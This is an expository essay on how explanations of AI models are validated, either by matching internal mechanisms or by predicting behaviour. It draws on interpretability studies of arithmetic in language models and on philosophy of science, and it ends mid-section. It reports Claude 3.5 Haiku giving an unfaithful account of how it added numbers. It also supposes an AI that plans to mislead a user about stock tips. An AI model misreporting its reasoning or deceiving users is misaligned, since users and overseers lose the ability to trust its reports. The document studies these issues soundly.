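# Validating explanations of AI models: internal mechanism or predictive success

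## Explanations of model behaviour and the two ways of checking them

An explanation of a model's behaviour is an account of why a trained AI model gave a particular output. A judge who receives a risk score from a model may want one, and so may an engineer whose model keeps making the same mistake. There are broadly two ways to check whether an explanation is correct. One is to look inside the model and compare the explanation with the model's computation. The other is to give the model new inputs and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies. Researchers disagree about which check, if either, can establish that an explanation is correct.

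A model's *behaviour* is the outputs it gives to inputs, including inputs nobody has tried yet. Its *mechanism* is its parts, what they compute, and how they interact to produce those outputs.

### What is inside a trained network

A language model is a neural network: a very large mathematical function that takes in a text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for each token that could come next. The fixed numbers in this function are its weights. Training sets them, by nudging them over and over in whatever direction improves the network's predictions on a huge body of text. The numbers that the network computes from one particular input, on its way to an output, are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the work runs through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, its hidden state, which every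 layer updates by addition:

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. The term $a^{l}$ comes from the layer's attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{l}$ comes from its multilayer perceptron, a set of simple units (neurons) that processes each token position separately.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process, not the algorithm a network learns, and that this algorithm can be strange. One of its examples is a small transformer that learned clock-style addition, where the count wraps round past a fixed number. A person might do this with simple carries, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms (roughly, on waves), which researchers understood only in retrospect.

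This ignorance is odd because researchers can see everything in the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the researcher to a physicist who could see and move every particle at will. The researcher can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and change any number at any moment, and still not understand the system. GPT-J, one of three open models whose arithmetic Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) analysed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, has six billion weights and 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each. Someone could read a complete and accurate printout of every multiplication it performs for one addition problem without finding out whether the network had carried a one. Labelling the neurons one by one does not help much either, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.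 An explanation has to omit nearly all of this detail, so it can omit something important.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Haiku is a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate Haiku's activations. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a meaning that a person can name. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on this prompt.

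In the graph, the model computes the sum along parallel paths. In one, features for the rough size of the two numbers feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds one for "the sum is near 92". In another, the last digits 6 and 9 feed a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they narrow it to 95.

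Then the researchers asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph shows no such step. The researchers also traced the 95 within this conversation, in case the conversation had switched Haiku to another method, and found the same features.

A self-explanation is a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an output. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch between how the model explains sums and how it does them to training. In their account, the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to do sums by a different process, which adjusted its weights until the answers were correct. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the more general reason that networks tend to compute along several pathways at once,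 while a short, readable account can describe only one.

Haiku answered before anyone asked for a reason, so its explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. But a model that writes out the columns before answering may well use the carry it has written.

Both accounts arrive at 95, so the answer itself does not favour either. Which one is correct, and how could anyone tell?

### Changing the inside, changing the input

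An *internal intervention* is a change that a researcher makes to a model's activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. The graph needs this kind of test more than most explanations do, because it describes the imitation network and is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. So the Anthropic team set groups of features to the negative of their normal values while Haiku was doing the sum. When they did this to the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98.

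That result fits both accounts. Parallel paths would explain why the size survived and the last digit changed, but a schoolbook adder that took the 6 for a 9 would also give 98, because nine and nine make 18 and there is still a one to carry. (Suppressing the 9 instead gave 91, where the same logic would predict 92, so the exact digits are weak evidence.) Two other results separate the accounts better. When the last-digit features became less active, the "near 92" features stayed mostly as they were, which suggests that the estimate of size does not depend on the ones column. And when the team suppressed the addition-table entry for 6 and 9, the answer spread over a range of 5. A column-by-column adder that had lost its ones digit would still have a tens digit, so its guesses should spread over a whole block of ten. The narrower range fits a rough estimate of size without a last digit to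 make it exact.

The result about the "near 92" features deserves somewhat less weight, because Lindsey and colleagues warn that their way of intervening guarantees some of the internal effects in advance. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's outputs. They also report an output result for the same sum, from a bibliography in which Haiku had to supply the year of volume 36 of a journal whose count starts from 1959. Replacing the table entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998. However, the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes.

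An *input counterfactual* is an edited input used to test whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should, without altering the model's internals. For example, 36 + 59 can be changed to 36 + 52. If the model adds in columns, it gets 8 in the ones, carries nothing, gets 8 in the tens and answers 88. If it works along parallel paths, it gets a size somewhere in the high eighties and a last digit of 8, and also answers 88. A model that had merely memorised 95 as the thing to write after "36 +" would fail this test. But neither this sum nor any other that the model gets right can distinguish the two explanations, because both procedures are correct ways to add.

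The sums a model gets wrong are also evidence about its mechanism, and they can be collected without examining the model's internals. Mid-sized models make plenty of these mistakes. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Kantamneni and Tegmark measured an accuracy of 80.5% for GPT-J and 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B, another open model, compared with 98.0% for Llama3.1-8B. If a model adds digit by digit, as taught in school, and drops a carry, its answer will be ten too low, and this will happen only on sums that have a carry. If it instead combines an exact last digit with a rough estimate of the sum's size, its answer could be ten too low or ten too high, with or without a carry.

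In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the open model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems that each added three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated the value carried in from the columns to its right, before rounding down to a whole number. If that value is 1.51, the correct carry is 1; if it is 0.98, the correct carry is 0, but only just. The model's errors clustered where the value was close to a whole number. This fits Wen and colleagues' explanation that the network holds the carry as a noisy, continuous quantity and then rounds it down. The pattern is not conclusive on its own, because a careless adder using the schoolbook method would also show some clustering. A slip of one unit in a lower column only affects the next column when the total is already near the threshold.

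If a model writes its working before the answer, researchers can also edit the working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which the prompt contains a half-finished column addition and the experimenters change only the carry into the next column. A model that uses the written carry should then get a different digit in that column.

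Findings about Haiku may not hold for other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the three models they studied represent each number on a helix, a line combined with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and add by turning these circles like the dial of a clock. They tested this mainly with activation patching, another internal intervention. They ran the model on one sum and saved the hidden state at the first number, then inserted that state while running the model on a different sum and measured how much this raised its score for the first sum's answer. In GPT-J, the saved state raised the score by 8.34 points at the best layer, and a substitute calculated from the helix alone raised it by 7.21. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers' helices into the helix for their sum.

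This and the account of parallel paths may be two descriptions of similar machinery rather than rival explanations, since a circle of period 10 in effect records a number's last digit and the line gives its size. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that a single circle can be ambiguous. On a circle of period 5, the number 14 looks the same as 4, 9 and 19, and it takes a circle of period 20 to tell these four numbers apart.

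There is evidence of carrying in other models. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that simple classifiers can detect carries in the activations of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for separate digits in Llama 3 8B, where a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, produces a given behaviour. It concludes that some further mechanism probably handles the carry. So "I carried the one" might be closer to the truth if a Llama model wrote it, but this is uncertain because a classifier can find information in the activations that the network never uses.

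### Truth, evidence and usefulness

People who debate how to validate explanations often conflate three questions: what makes an explanation true, what counts as evidence for it, and what makes it useful.

Whether an explanation is true depends on what it is about. "I carried the one" is a correct way to show that 36 and 59 make 95, but if the tracing is right, it is false as a report of how Haiku reached 95. Even when people agree that an explanation is about a model's behaviour, they disagree about which facts it has to get right: the mechanism, the model's outputs on further inputs, or the effects of interventions.

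A test can provide evidence about a claim without defining what the claim means. Someone who thinks a true explanation must match the model's mechanism can accept a correctly predicted 88 as weak evidence that an explanation does so. Likewise, a person who cares only about predicting outputs can still examine the model's internals in the hope of making better predictions.

An explanation can be useful even if it is false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a system that highlights the words on which a model supposedly based its output. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right outputs more and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. GPT-J's printout,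 by contrast, is entirely true but useless.

Some respected definitions combine the question of whether an explanation correctly describes a model's mechanisms with the question of whether it is useful. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals. That is a sensible aim for a research field, but it requires the knowledge to be both true of the mechanisms and useful, and an explanation can meet either condition without the other. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, say that the quality of an explanation depends on the goals and abilities of its reader. But whether an explanation is right about the mechanism, such as whether Haiku carried a one, does not depend on the reader.

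### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, the usual word for an explanation's fit to its model, has two senses. *Behavioural faithfulness* means that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. *Explanatory faithfulness* means that the steps of the explanation match the steps of the model's computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness more exactly. An explanation $E$ is faithful in this sense to a model $M$ over a distribution of inputs $D$ to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ that $E$ gives for each layer $i$ closely match the model's actual activations $x_i$ on inputs from $D$.

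By this definition, the carry account is behaviourally faithful to Haiku for every sum that Haiku gets right, but explanatorily unfaithful if the tracing is correct. To apply the definition strictly, someone would first have to specify which activations would represent a carry if there were one, because an explanation in English does not include that information. Gauderis and colleagues adopt the distinction and add that a comparison of overall outputs, however strict, can establish only behavioural faithfulness.

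Two models can produce identical outputs through different steps. For example, two adders can both be correct when one uses carries and the other uses parallel paths. They are a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much of the work they surveyed, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a person. "I carried the one" is very plausible because most people would say the same about themselves. Researchers usually credit Jacovi and Goldberg with separating plausibility from faithfulness. The terms are older, and Jacovi and Goldberg trace "faithful" interpretability back to a work of 1985, but they found that many authors conflated the two properties or never said which one they were testing. They asked for separate tests. By faithfulness they meant an accurate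 picture of the model's reasoning process, which is the explanatory sense. They ruled out human ratings as a measure of it, arguing that a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They worried most about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that is wrong about how the model got there.

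They also doubted that anyone would ever produce a perfectly faithful explanation. Every explanation is an approximation, so it will fail to match the model on some input, and a critic who looks hard enough will find that input. They instead proposed degrees of faithfulness, which could vary across models, tasks and regions of inputs.

The distinction is still standard, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. They can read every activation, but an explanation has to match the steps in the model's decision-making, and researchers must first find those steps in the activation values.

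## The view that an explanation must match the mechanism inside

An explanation of a behaviour is correct, on one view, only if it describes the mechanism that produces that behaviour. By this standard, an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds could predict every sum the model writes and still be wrong. Philosophers of science developed this view in reaction to an older theory that explaining an event and predicting it take the same kind of reasoning.

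### Explanation as prediction after the fact

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury drops a little and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube widens and the mercury level falls. The mercury then warms and expands much more than the glass did, so the level rises.

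This explanation combines statements about particular conditions (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, it is in hot water) with general laws (how much glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). If the conditions are $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the laws are $L_1, \dots, L_r$, and $E$ is the sentence that describes what happened, then the explanation is a logical deduction:

$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\; L_1, \dots, L_r \;\Rightarrow\; E$$

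Hempel and Oppenheim add that the laws must be necessary for the deduction, and that the premises must be testable and true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but rejected this because a correct explanation could then stop being correct when new evidence came in.

Anyone who had known the conditions and the laws in advance could have used the same deduction to predict what the mercury would do. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. They differ only in whether people already know that $E$ happened when the argument is given. An explanation that could not have served as a prediction is incomplete. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" is an example, since plenty of cars with blown tyres stay upright. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, calls the theory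 the covering-law model, the name still used today.

If the theory is right, researchers hardly need to look inside an AI model to validate an explanation of it. A true general rule would explain Haiku's outputs as long as it counted as a law and an observer could derive the outputs from it.

### Barometers and flagpoles

Leaving statistical cases aside, the theory claims that every explanation could have been a prediction and that every prediction of the right logical form is an explanation. Critics attacked both claims, as Salmon recounts in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a chapter of his history of the subject. Michael Scriven denied the first, citing evolutionary biology, which explains how species came to be as they are but could not have predicted it. But good predictions that explain nothing are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to validate explanations by prediction.

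Suppose a storm always follows a sharp drop in a working barometer's reading. Someone who sees the drop can deduce from a true law and a true condition that a storm is coming. But the drop does not explain the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both.

The flagpole, an example from Sylvain Bromberger, makes a related point with a little trigonometry. A pole of height $h$, with the sun at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, casts a shadow of length

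$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow. Someone who knows the shadow's length $s$ and the sun's elevation $\theta$ can deduce the pole's height, $h = s\tan\theta$, just as rigorously, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is 10 metres tall.

Long before Newton, sailors could predict the tides from the moon's position and phase. According to Salmon, they had no explanation of the tides, and nobody had one until Newton supplied the causal connection.

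All the premises in these examples are true, so requiring true premises does not exclude them. A true premise can also be irrelevant to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* repeats Salmon's example of John Jones, who regularly takes birth-control pills. No man who regularly takes them becomes pregnant, so Jones will not.

Suppose a risk model uses only a defendant's number of previous arrests, which happens to be higher in certain postcodes. A court official notices that defendants from those postcodes get high scores, and this rule predicts new scores well. As an explanation, though, the rule is false, because it implies that the model uses postcodes.

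### Causes and mechanisms

The obvious fix is to require an explanation to cite causes. Defenders of the covering-law model did not find this very helpful, because they thought causation itself needed an analysis, which they hoped to give in terms of laws. Salmon therefore had to give an account of what a cause is.

He first proposed that a factor helps to explain an outcome if it changes the outcome's probability. This rules out Jones's pills as an explanation, since they make no difference to a man's chance of pregnancy. However, probabilities leave much of the causal structure undetermined. If $B$ causes both $A$ and $C$, the three can show the same pattern of statistical dependence as they would if $A$ caused $B$ and $B$ caused $C$.

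By 1984 Salmon had turned to physical processes. In this later account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A scuffed baseball, for example, carries the scuff with it as it moves. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a distortion made at one spot disappears as the shadow moves on. Explaining an event means tracing the processes that led to it and the interactions in which they changed each other. Whether a process can carry a mark depends on what would happen if someone changed it, and James Woodward later built an account of explanation directly on such questions.

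A trace can easily include irrelevant details. When a chalked cue ball hits another ball, some chalk rubs off, which is part of the causal story of the collision but does not affect where the balls go. The new mechanists, philosophers who worked mostly on biology, emphasised how parts work together. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". On this account, explaining a behaviour means saying what the parts are, what each of them does and how their arrangement produces the behaviour.

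In *When Mechanistic Models Explain* (2006), Carl Craver distinguishes describing a phenomenon from explaining it. His main example is a set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations reproduce the pulse very well. One of them raises a variable to the fourth power, which Hodgkin and Huxley chose because it fitted their measurements. They warned that this fit was no evidence for any particular account of how the membrane lets ions through. Craver agrees that the equations only summarise this process, and he thinks biologists explained it only when they worked out how channels in the membrane open and close.

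David Kaplan and Craver turned this into a rule in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations between those features. A schoolbook explanation of Haiku's sum has a variable for the carry, and the tens digit depends on it. For this explanation to satisfy the rule, the network must contain something that represents the carry and causally affects the tens digit.

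The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had drawn a similar distinction for computer models of the mind in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs. It is strongly equivalent only if it also uses the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Two programs can sort names into identical lists using different algorithms. One repeatedly compares neighbouring names and swaps those in the wrong order, which can take 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 names. Another sorts small groups and merges them, which takes fewer than 10,000. Pylyshyn wanted evidence beyond the outputs, such as how a person's response times grow with the difficulty of the problem. Timing evidence is harder to get from a standard transformer, which runs through the same layers for each token whether the problem is easy or hard.

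### The explanation inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this tradition to neural networks. They note that trained networks often do well on inputs that were not in their training data, and argue that a network can do this only if training has built some of the regularities in the data into its internal structure. They use the term *ur-explanation* (the German prefix means "original") for an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation must match the ur-explanation to be explanatorily faithful.

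An explanation has to match the model's mechanism at the level of the algorithm. Saying that Haiku is adding two numbers states the task but not the method. A complete printout of the multiplications, like the one imagined for GPT-J, is too detailed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a printout amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. It gets a perfect score on their test of faithfulness, but they still do not consider it a good explanation. Their definition can therefore exclude false explanations, but identifying good ones requires another criterion, such as brevity.

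They also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents something. To represent a carry, a pattern has to contain information about whether there is one. The network also has to use that information, so that it adds less accurately when the information is removed. Finally, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If a researcher copies it into a run on a sum without a carry, the network should become more likely to treat that sum as if it had one.

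Ayonrinde and Jaburi then define mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, by four marks that its explanations must have:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling methods around it. Reading the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer counts as the study of a system.
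- **Ontic.** The things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed the bottle and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" goes step by step from cause to effect, but there is no aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives a continuous chain of causes without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" mentions real things but no steps.
- **Falsifiable.** Some possible result would count against it.

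Their example of a metal rod shows how far this is from the covering-law model. Anyone can deduce from the law "all metals expand when heated" that a heated rod will get longer, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not accept this as a causal-mechanistic explanation. They require one that describes how heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. "I carried the one", as an account of Haiku, does describe a chain of causes, and a researcher could refute it. If the tracing of Haiku's computation is right, the account fails because the carry, like the aether, does not exist.

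Researchers cannot compare an explanation with the ur-explanation directly, because nobody has a copy of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead borrow an argument from philosophers who defend the truth of scientific theories on the grounds that the success of a false theory would be a miracle. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass the tests for representation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were far from the truth. This view therefore also relies on prediction, with successful predictions of the network's internal states serving as evidence that the explanation is true. The argument depends on how strict the tests are, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the significance levels researchers use in practice may be much too weak to support the conclusion. They also hold that a network has just one ur-explanation,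 although current methods can find several candidate mechanisms for the same behaviour.

Their best reason for requiring an explanation to match the mechanism is about trust. A model has too many possible inputs to list, so any account of its behaviour has to leave some out or group different ones together, and it may fail on the inputs that nobody considered. They give the example of an AI that recommends a stock. Its record of good tips is some reason to believe it, but a weak one if the AI has its own aims and may be planning to mislead the user. A user who could check the AI's reasons for the recommendation would not have to rely on that record.

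### Matching part by part

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition compares an explanation with the network layer by layer. Gauderis and colleagues, a group that includes Ayonrinde, argued in May 2026 that layers may be the wrong units. Developers choose how many layers a network has, and a computation spread over several layers could be flattened into fewer. Researchers have also found circuits that run across layers. Their newer definition therefore applies to any division of the model into parts.

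It describes a model in two ways. A diagram shows the parts and how they connect, and for each part $p$ there is a function $F(p)$ that the part computes. An explanation can label a part because of its place in the diagram; write this label $I_S(p)$. It can also label a function because of what it does; write this $I_C(F(p))$. Gauderis and colleagues require the two to agree for every part that the explanation covers:

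$$I_S(p) = I_C(F(p))$$

If a researcher labels a part "the carry" because it sits between the ones and the tens, but the part actually computes the rough size of the sum, the label does not match the mechanism and the explanation fails. An explanation that describes only the model's overall behavior does not label the parts at all.

Agreement is not enough, because someone could label every part "a mathematical function" and be right each time. So there is a further condition, *compositional faithfulness*. It must be possible to rebuild each part's function from its label, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $R$ turns labels back into functions and $d$ measures how far apart two functions are, then

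$$d\big(F(p),\, R(I_S(p))\big) \le \varepsilon$$

The label "adds two digits and keeps the last digit of the result" specifies an output for each of the 100 pairs of digits. For example, 6 and 9 give 5. If $d$ is the share of pairs on which this function and the network's part disagree, and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, then the label may be wrong on at most two pairs. The label "a mathematical function" can't be checked this way because it doesn't specify any outputs. Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that meets the tolerance.

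This definition improves on the layer-by-layer one because it specifies how close the match must be and by what measure, and because it can include causal tests, since $d$ can compare the functions on runs in which a researcher has intervened. Gauderis and colleagues also say that a match in every part guarantees a match in the behaviour of the whole. That is true when each part matches exactly, but if each part is allowed a small error, the errors can add up as one part feeds the next.

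Their procedure for finding the parts has a more serious gap. If a model's given parts are hard to interpret, they propose restructuring it into simpler ones. In the strict version, each old part is replaced by new parts that together compute the same function, so the new diagram still describes the old mechanism. In practice, they say, researchers loosen this and require only that the restructured model as a whole stays close to the original, but this test compares only outputs. Two adders that use different methods would pass it, even though a perfect explanation of one would be false of the other. A researcher who uses the looser version still has to show that the new parts match something in the original network.

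### If nobody can describe the mechanism

This view assumes that a network has a mechanism people can describe, but it may not have one. It might compute with what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect its behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a human. It might also have no compact method. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that some networks memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty heuristics. A person could understand every one of 10,000 such rules and still be unable to explain how the network does its task in any form shorter than the list.

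The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is their name for the assumption that this is not the usual case. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable intelligence; in its weak form, they can understand most of it. They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. The person they have in mind has plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. They do not argue that the principle is true, and nobody can yet test it, because it applies only to intelligences "within some explanatory complexity class" and they leave the definition of that class to future work.

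A mechanist can answer that the objection is about what people can know. If people could not understand Haiku's method, that would not make "I carried the one" any truer. This answer seems right, but it makes the view less useful. A judge who insists on a mechanistic explanation of a risk score may be asking for something nobody can provide, and she would then have grounds under this view to reject every explanation she is offered.

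Researchers did come to understand the small transformer that learned clock-style addition, which gives some reason for optimism. But that network had only one task, and when applied to Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues' method gave satisfying insight in only a minority of cases. Gauderis and colleagues note that their theorems do not depend on the principle. They say that if a network has no simpler description in human terms, the failure to find one will show this. But researchers can also fail to find a simpler description that does exist, so the search would have to be very thorough.

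### How close is close enough

Every mechanistic explanation leaves things out, and most simplify what they keep, so whether an explanation matches a network depends on how much error one accepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant this, quoting Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that one must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on the purpose. For example, guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a closer match than nudging its outputs in one direction.

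If Wen and colleagues are right that Qwen3-4B rounds down a noisy carry when it adds, "it carries the one" is a close enough explanation for most purposes. But it would not explain why the model gets certain sums wrong, because those errors would come from the noise, which the simpler account leaves out.

The freedom to choose could also make the view trivial. If a researcher treats the entire network as a single part, compositional faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network give similar outputs, which is all that behavioural faithfulness requires. So mechanists need a way to specify how finely an explanation must divide a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* reports that mechanists have generally declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions for what counts as a mechanism. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation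 and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that their account does not do enough to settle which parts and what level of detail a correct explanation should use.

Kaplan and Craver's rule suggests a partial answer. Under this rule, the variables in a model must correspond to something real, but the model can leave out details of the mechanism. How closely an explanation must match the mechanism therefore depends on what the explanation mentions. "Haiku adds the two numbers" mentions no inner parts, so correct outputs may be enough to support it. "Haiku carried the one" mentions a step between the ones and the tens, so anyone who defends it has to find that step in the network and cannot fall back on a coarser description that omits it.

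## The view that an explanation must predict behaviour

People who ask why a model gave one defendant a high risk score often want to know how it will score the next defendant. On the view that an explanation must serve this aim, it is correct to the extent that it lets someone predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The mechanism matters only if knowing it improves the predictions. If the account that Haiku adds by the schoolbook method and the account that it uses parallel paths led people to expect the same answer to every sum, they would be equally correct.

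### Tampering with the barometer

The covering-law theory also tied explanation to prediction, and the barometer was a problem for it because a barometer's reading predicts storms without explaining them. A defender of the predictive view can answer by testing more of the explanation's predictions. If a storm came because the barometer fell, then pushing the needle down by hand would bring on a storm, and jamming it would prevent one. Both predictions are false, so the explanation fails by the predictive view's own standard.

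The court official's postcode rule fails in the same way. The rule implies that if the official changes only the postcode in a defendant's file, and not the number of arrests, the score will change. The score stays the same because the model uses only arrests. The official can find out that the rule fails without looking inside the model.

The rule would still predict correctly on unedited files, though, because postcodes and arrests go together there. New inputs can expose this kind of false explanation only if they separate things that usually occur together. A defender of the view should therefore require correct predictions on edited inputs, including edits chosen by someone who doubts the explanation.

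### Friedman on assumptions, van Fraassen on questions

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known argument for judging theories by their predictions in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). Critics had called economic theory unrealistic because it treats people as selfish and able to calculate pleasure and pain instantly. Friedman replied that a theory's assumptions do not have to be realistic. For example, an observer can predict an expert billiards player's shots very well by assuming that he measures the angles by eye and works out the best shot from mathematical formulas, even though he does nothing of the kind.

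In the same spirit, one could say that Haiku adds as if it carried the one, and leave it at that.

Friedman also argued that no theory's assumptions are fully realistic, so we should ask whether they are close enough for the purpose, which we can only judge by how well the theory predicts. This challenges mechanists, who also have to decide how close a match is close enough. Friedman's standard for prediction was demanding. Conjectures and Refutations' *Milton Friedman's Methodology Essay* (2020), which calls his essay influential but bad, quotes him as wanting "correct predictions about the consequences of any change in circumstances", which would include the consequences of tampering with a barometer.

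Friedman may not have thought that predicting well is enough to make a theory good. Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, reads him as a causal realist, someone who thinks economics should discover real causes.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen went further. He called a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he held that science aims at such theories, and that a scientist who accepts one need only believe that it is empirically adequate. Mohler and Monton, in *Notes to Constructive Empiricism*, add that, for van Fraassen, science may have other aims, but truth about unobservable things is not one of them.

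Van Fraassen's view does not transfer neatly to AI, because researchers can print out every activation in a network, whereas nobody can see an electron. A follower of van Fraassen could therefore count activations among the things an explanation has to get right, and would then be asking for something close to explanatory faithfulness. The predictive view requires a further assumption that only outputs count. That assumption is reasonable for a user who sees only outputs, but the company that trained the model can also examine its activations.

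In *The Scientific Image* (1980), van Fraassen also argued that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that context determines what the question is. Someone who asks why a model gave a defendant a score of 8 may mean "rather than the 3 it gave his brother" or "rather than declining to give a score". The brothers' records might answer the first question, and the model's training the second. On this account, the correct explanation of an output depends on what someone wants to know about it.

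Van Fraassen used this idea to reply to the flagpole example with a story about a tower. A nobleman built it to a particular height so that its shadow would reach the terrace where he had first declared his love at sunset. Van Fraassen thought that in this case the length of the shadow does explain the height of the tower. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that he had put no real limits on what can be relevant to a question, so that almost anything could explain almost anything. Requiring explanations to predict the effects of edits would supply a limit. The nobleman's plan would meet this requirement, since a different plan would have produced a different tower, but the shadow's length would not, since shortening the shadow with a lamp wouldn't change the tower's height.

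### When nobody knows the true cause

For AI models, one argument for the predictive view is that predictions are easier to check than causes. An explanation can be compared with the true cause of an output only if someone knows that cause, and for most outputs of a large model nobody does. Lindsey and colleagues could trace only a minority of the prompts they tried, in a small model whose weights they had. But any definite explanation has consequences for other inputs, and anyone who can query the model can check them, even if the developer keeps its weights secret.

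Mechanists also rely on successful predictions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi do with predictions of activations. A defender of the predictive view could say that both sides test an explanation by its consequences, and that mechanists then add an unnecessary claim that the explanation matches the model's internal mechanism.

This is a good argument about evidence, but it does not show that prediction is what makes an explanation correct. A detective can test the claim that the butler did it only by checking its consequences, such as fingerprints and a missing key, but those consequences are not what the butler's guilt consists of. The defender's best answer is that everyone knows what the butler's guilt would mean, whereas mechanists have not agreed on which parts of a network an explanation must match or how closely. That is true of many explanations of AI models, but it is less convincing for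 "I carried the one", which makes a fairly clear claim about a step in the computation.

### Precision and generality

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's outputs on related inputs. The idea is older, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply it to explanations that language models write in their own words.

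In their set-up, a model receives an input $x$ and gives an output $o_x$ and an explanation $e_x$. An observer reads all three. For a new input $x'$, the observer either infers an output, written $h_{e_x}(x')$, or decides that the explanation does not settle the matter. Let $C^*$ be the set of new inputs that the explanation does settle. *Simulation precision* is the share of these on which the observer's inference matches what the model really does:

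$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\big[h_{e_x}(x') = o_{x'}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false.

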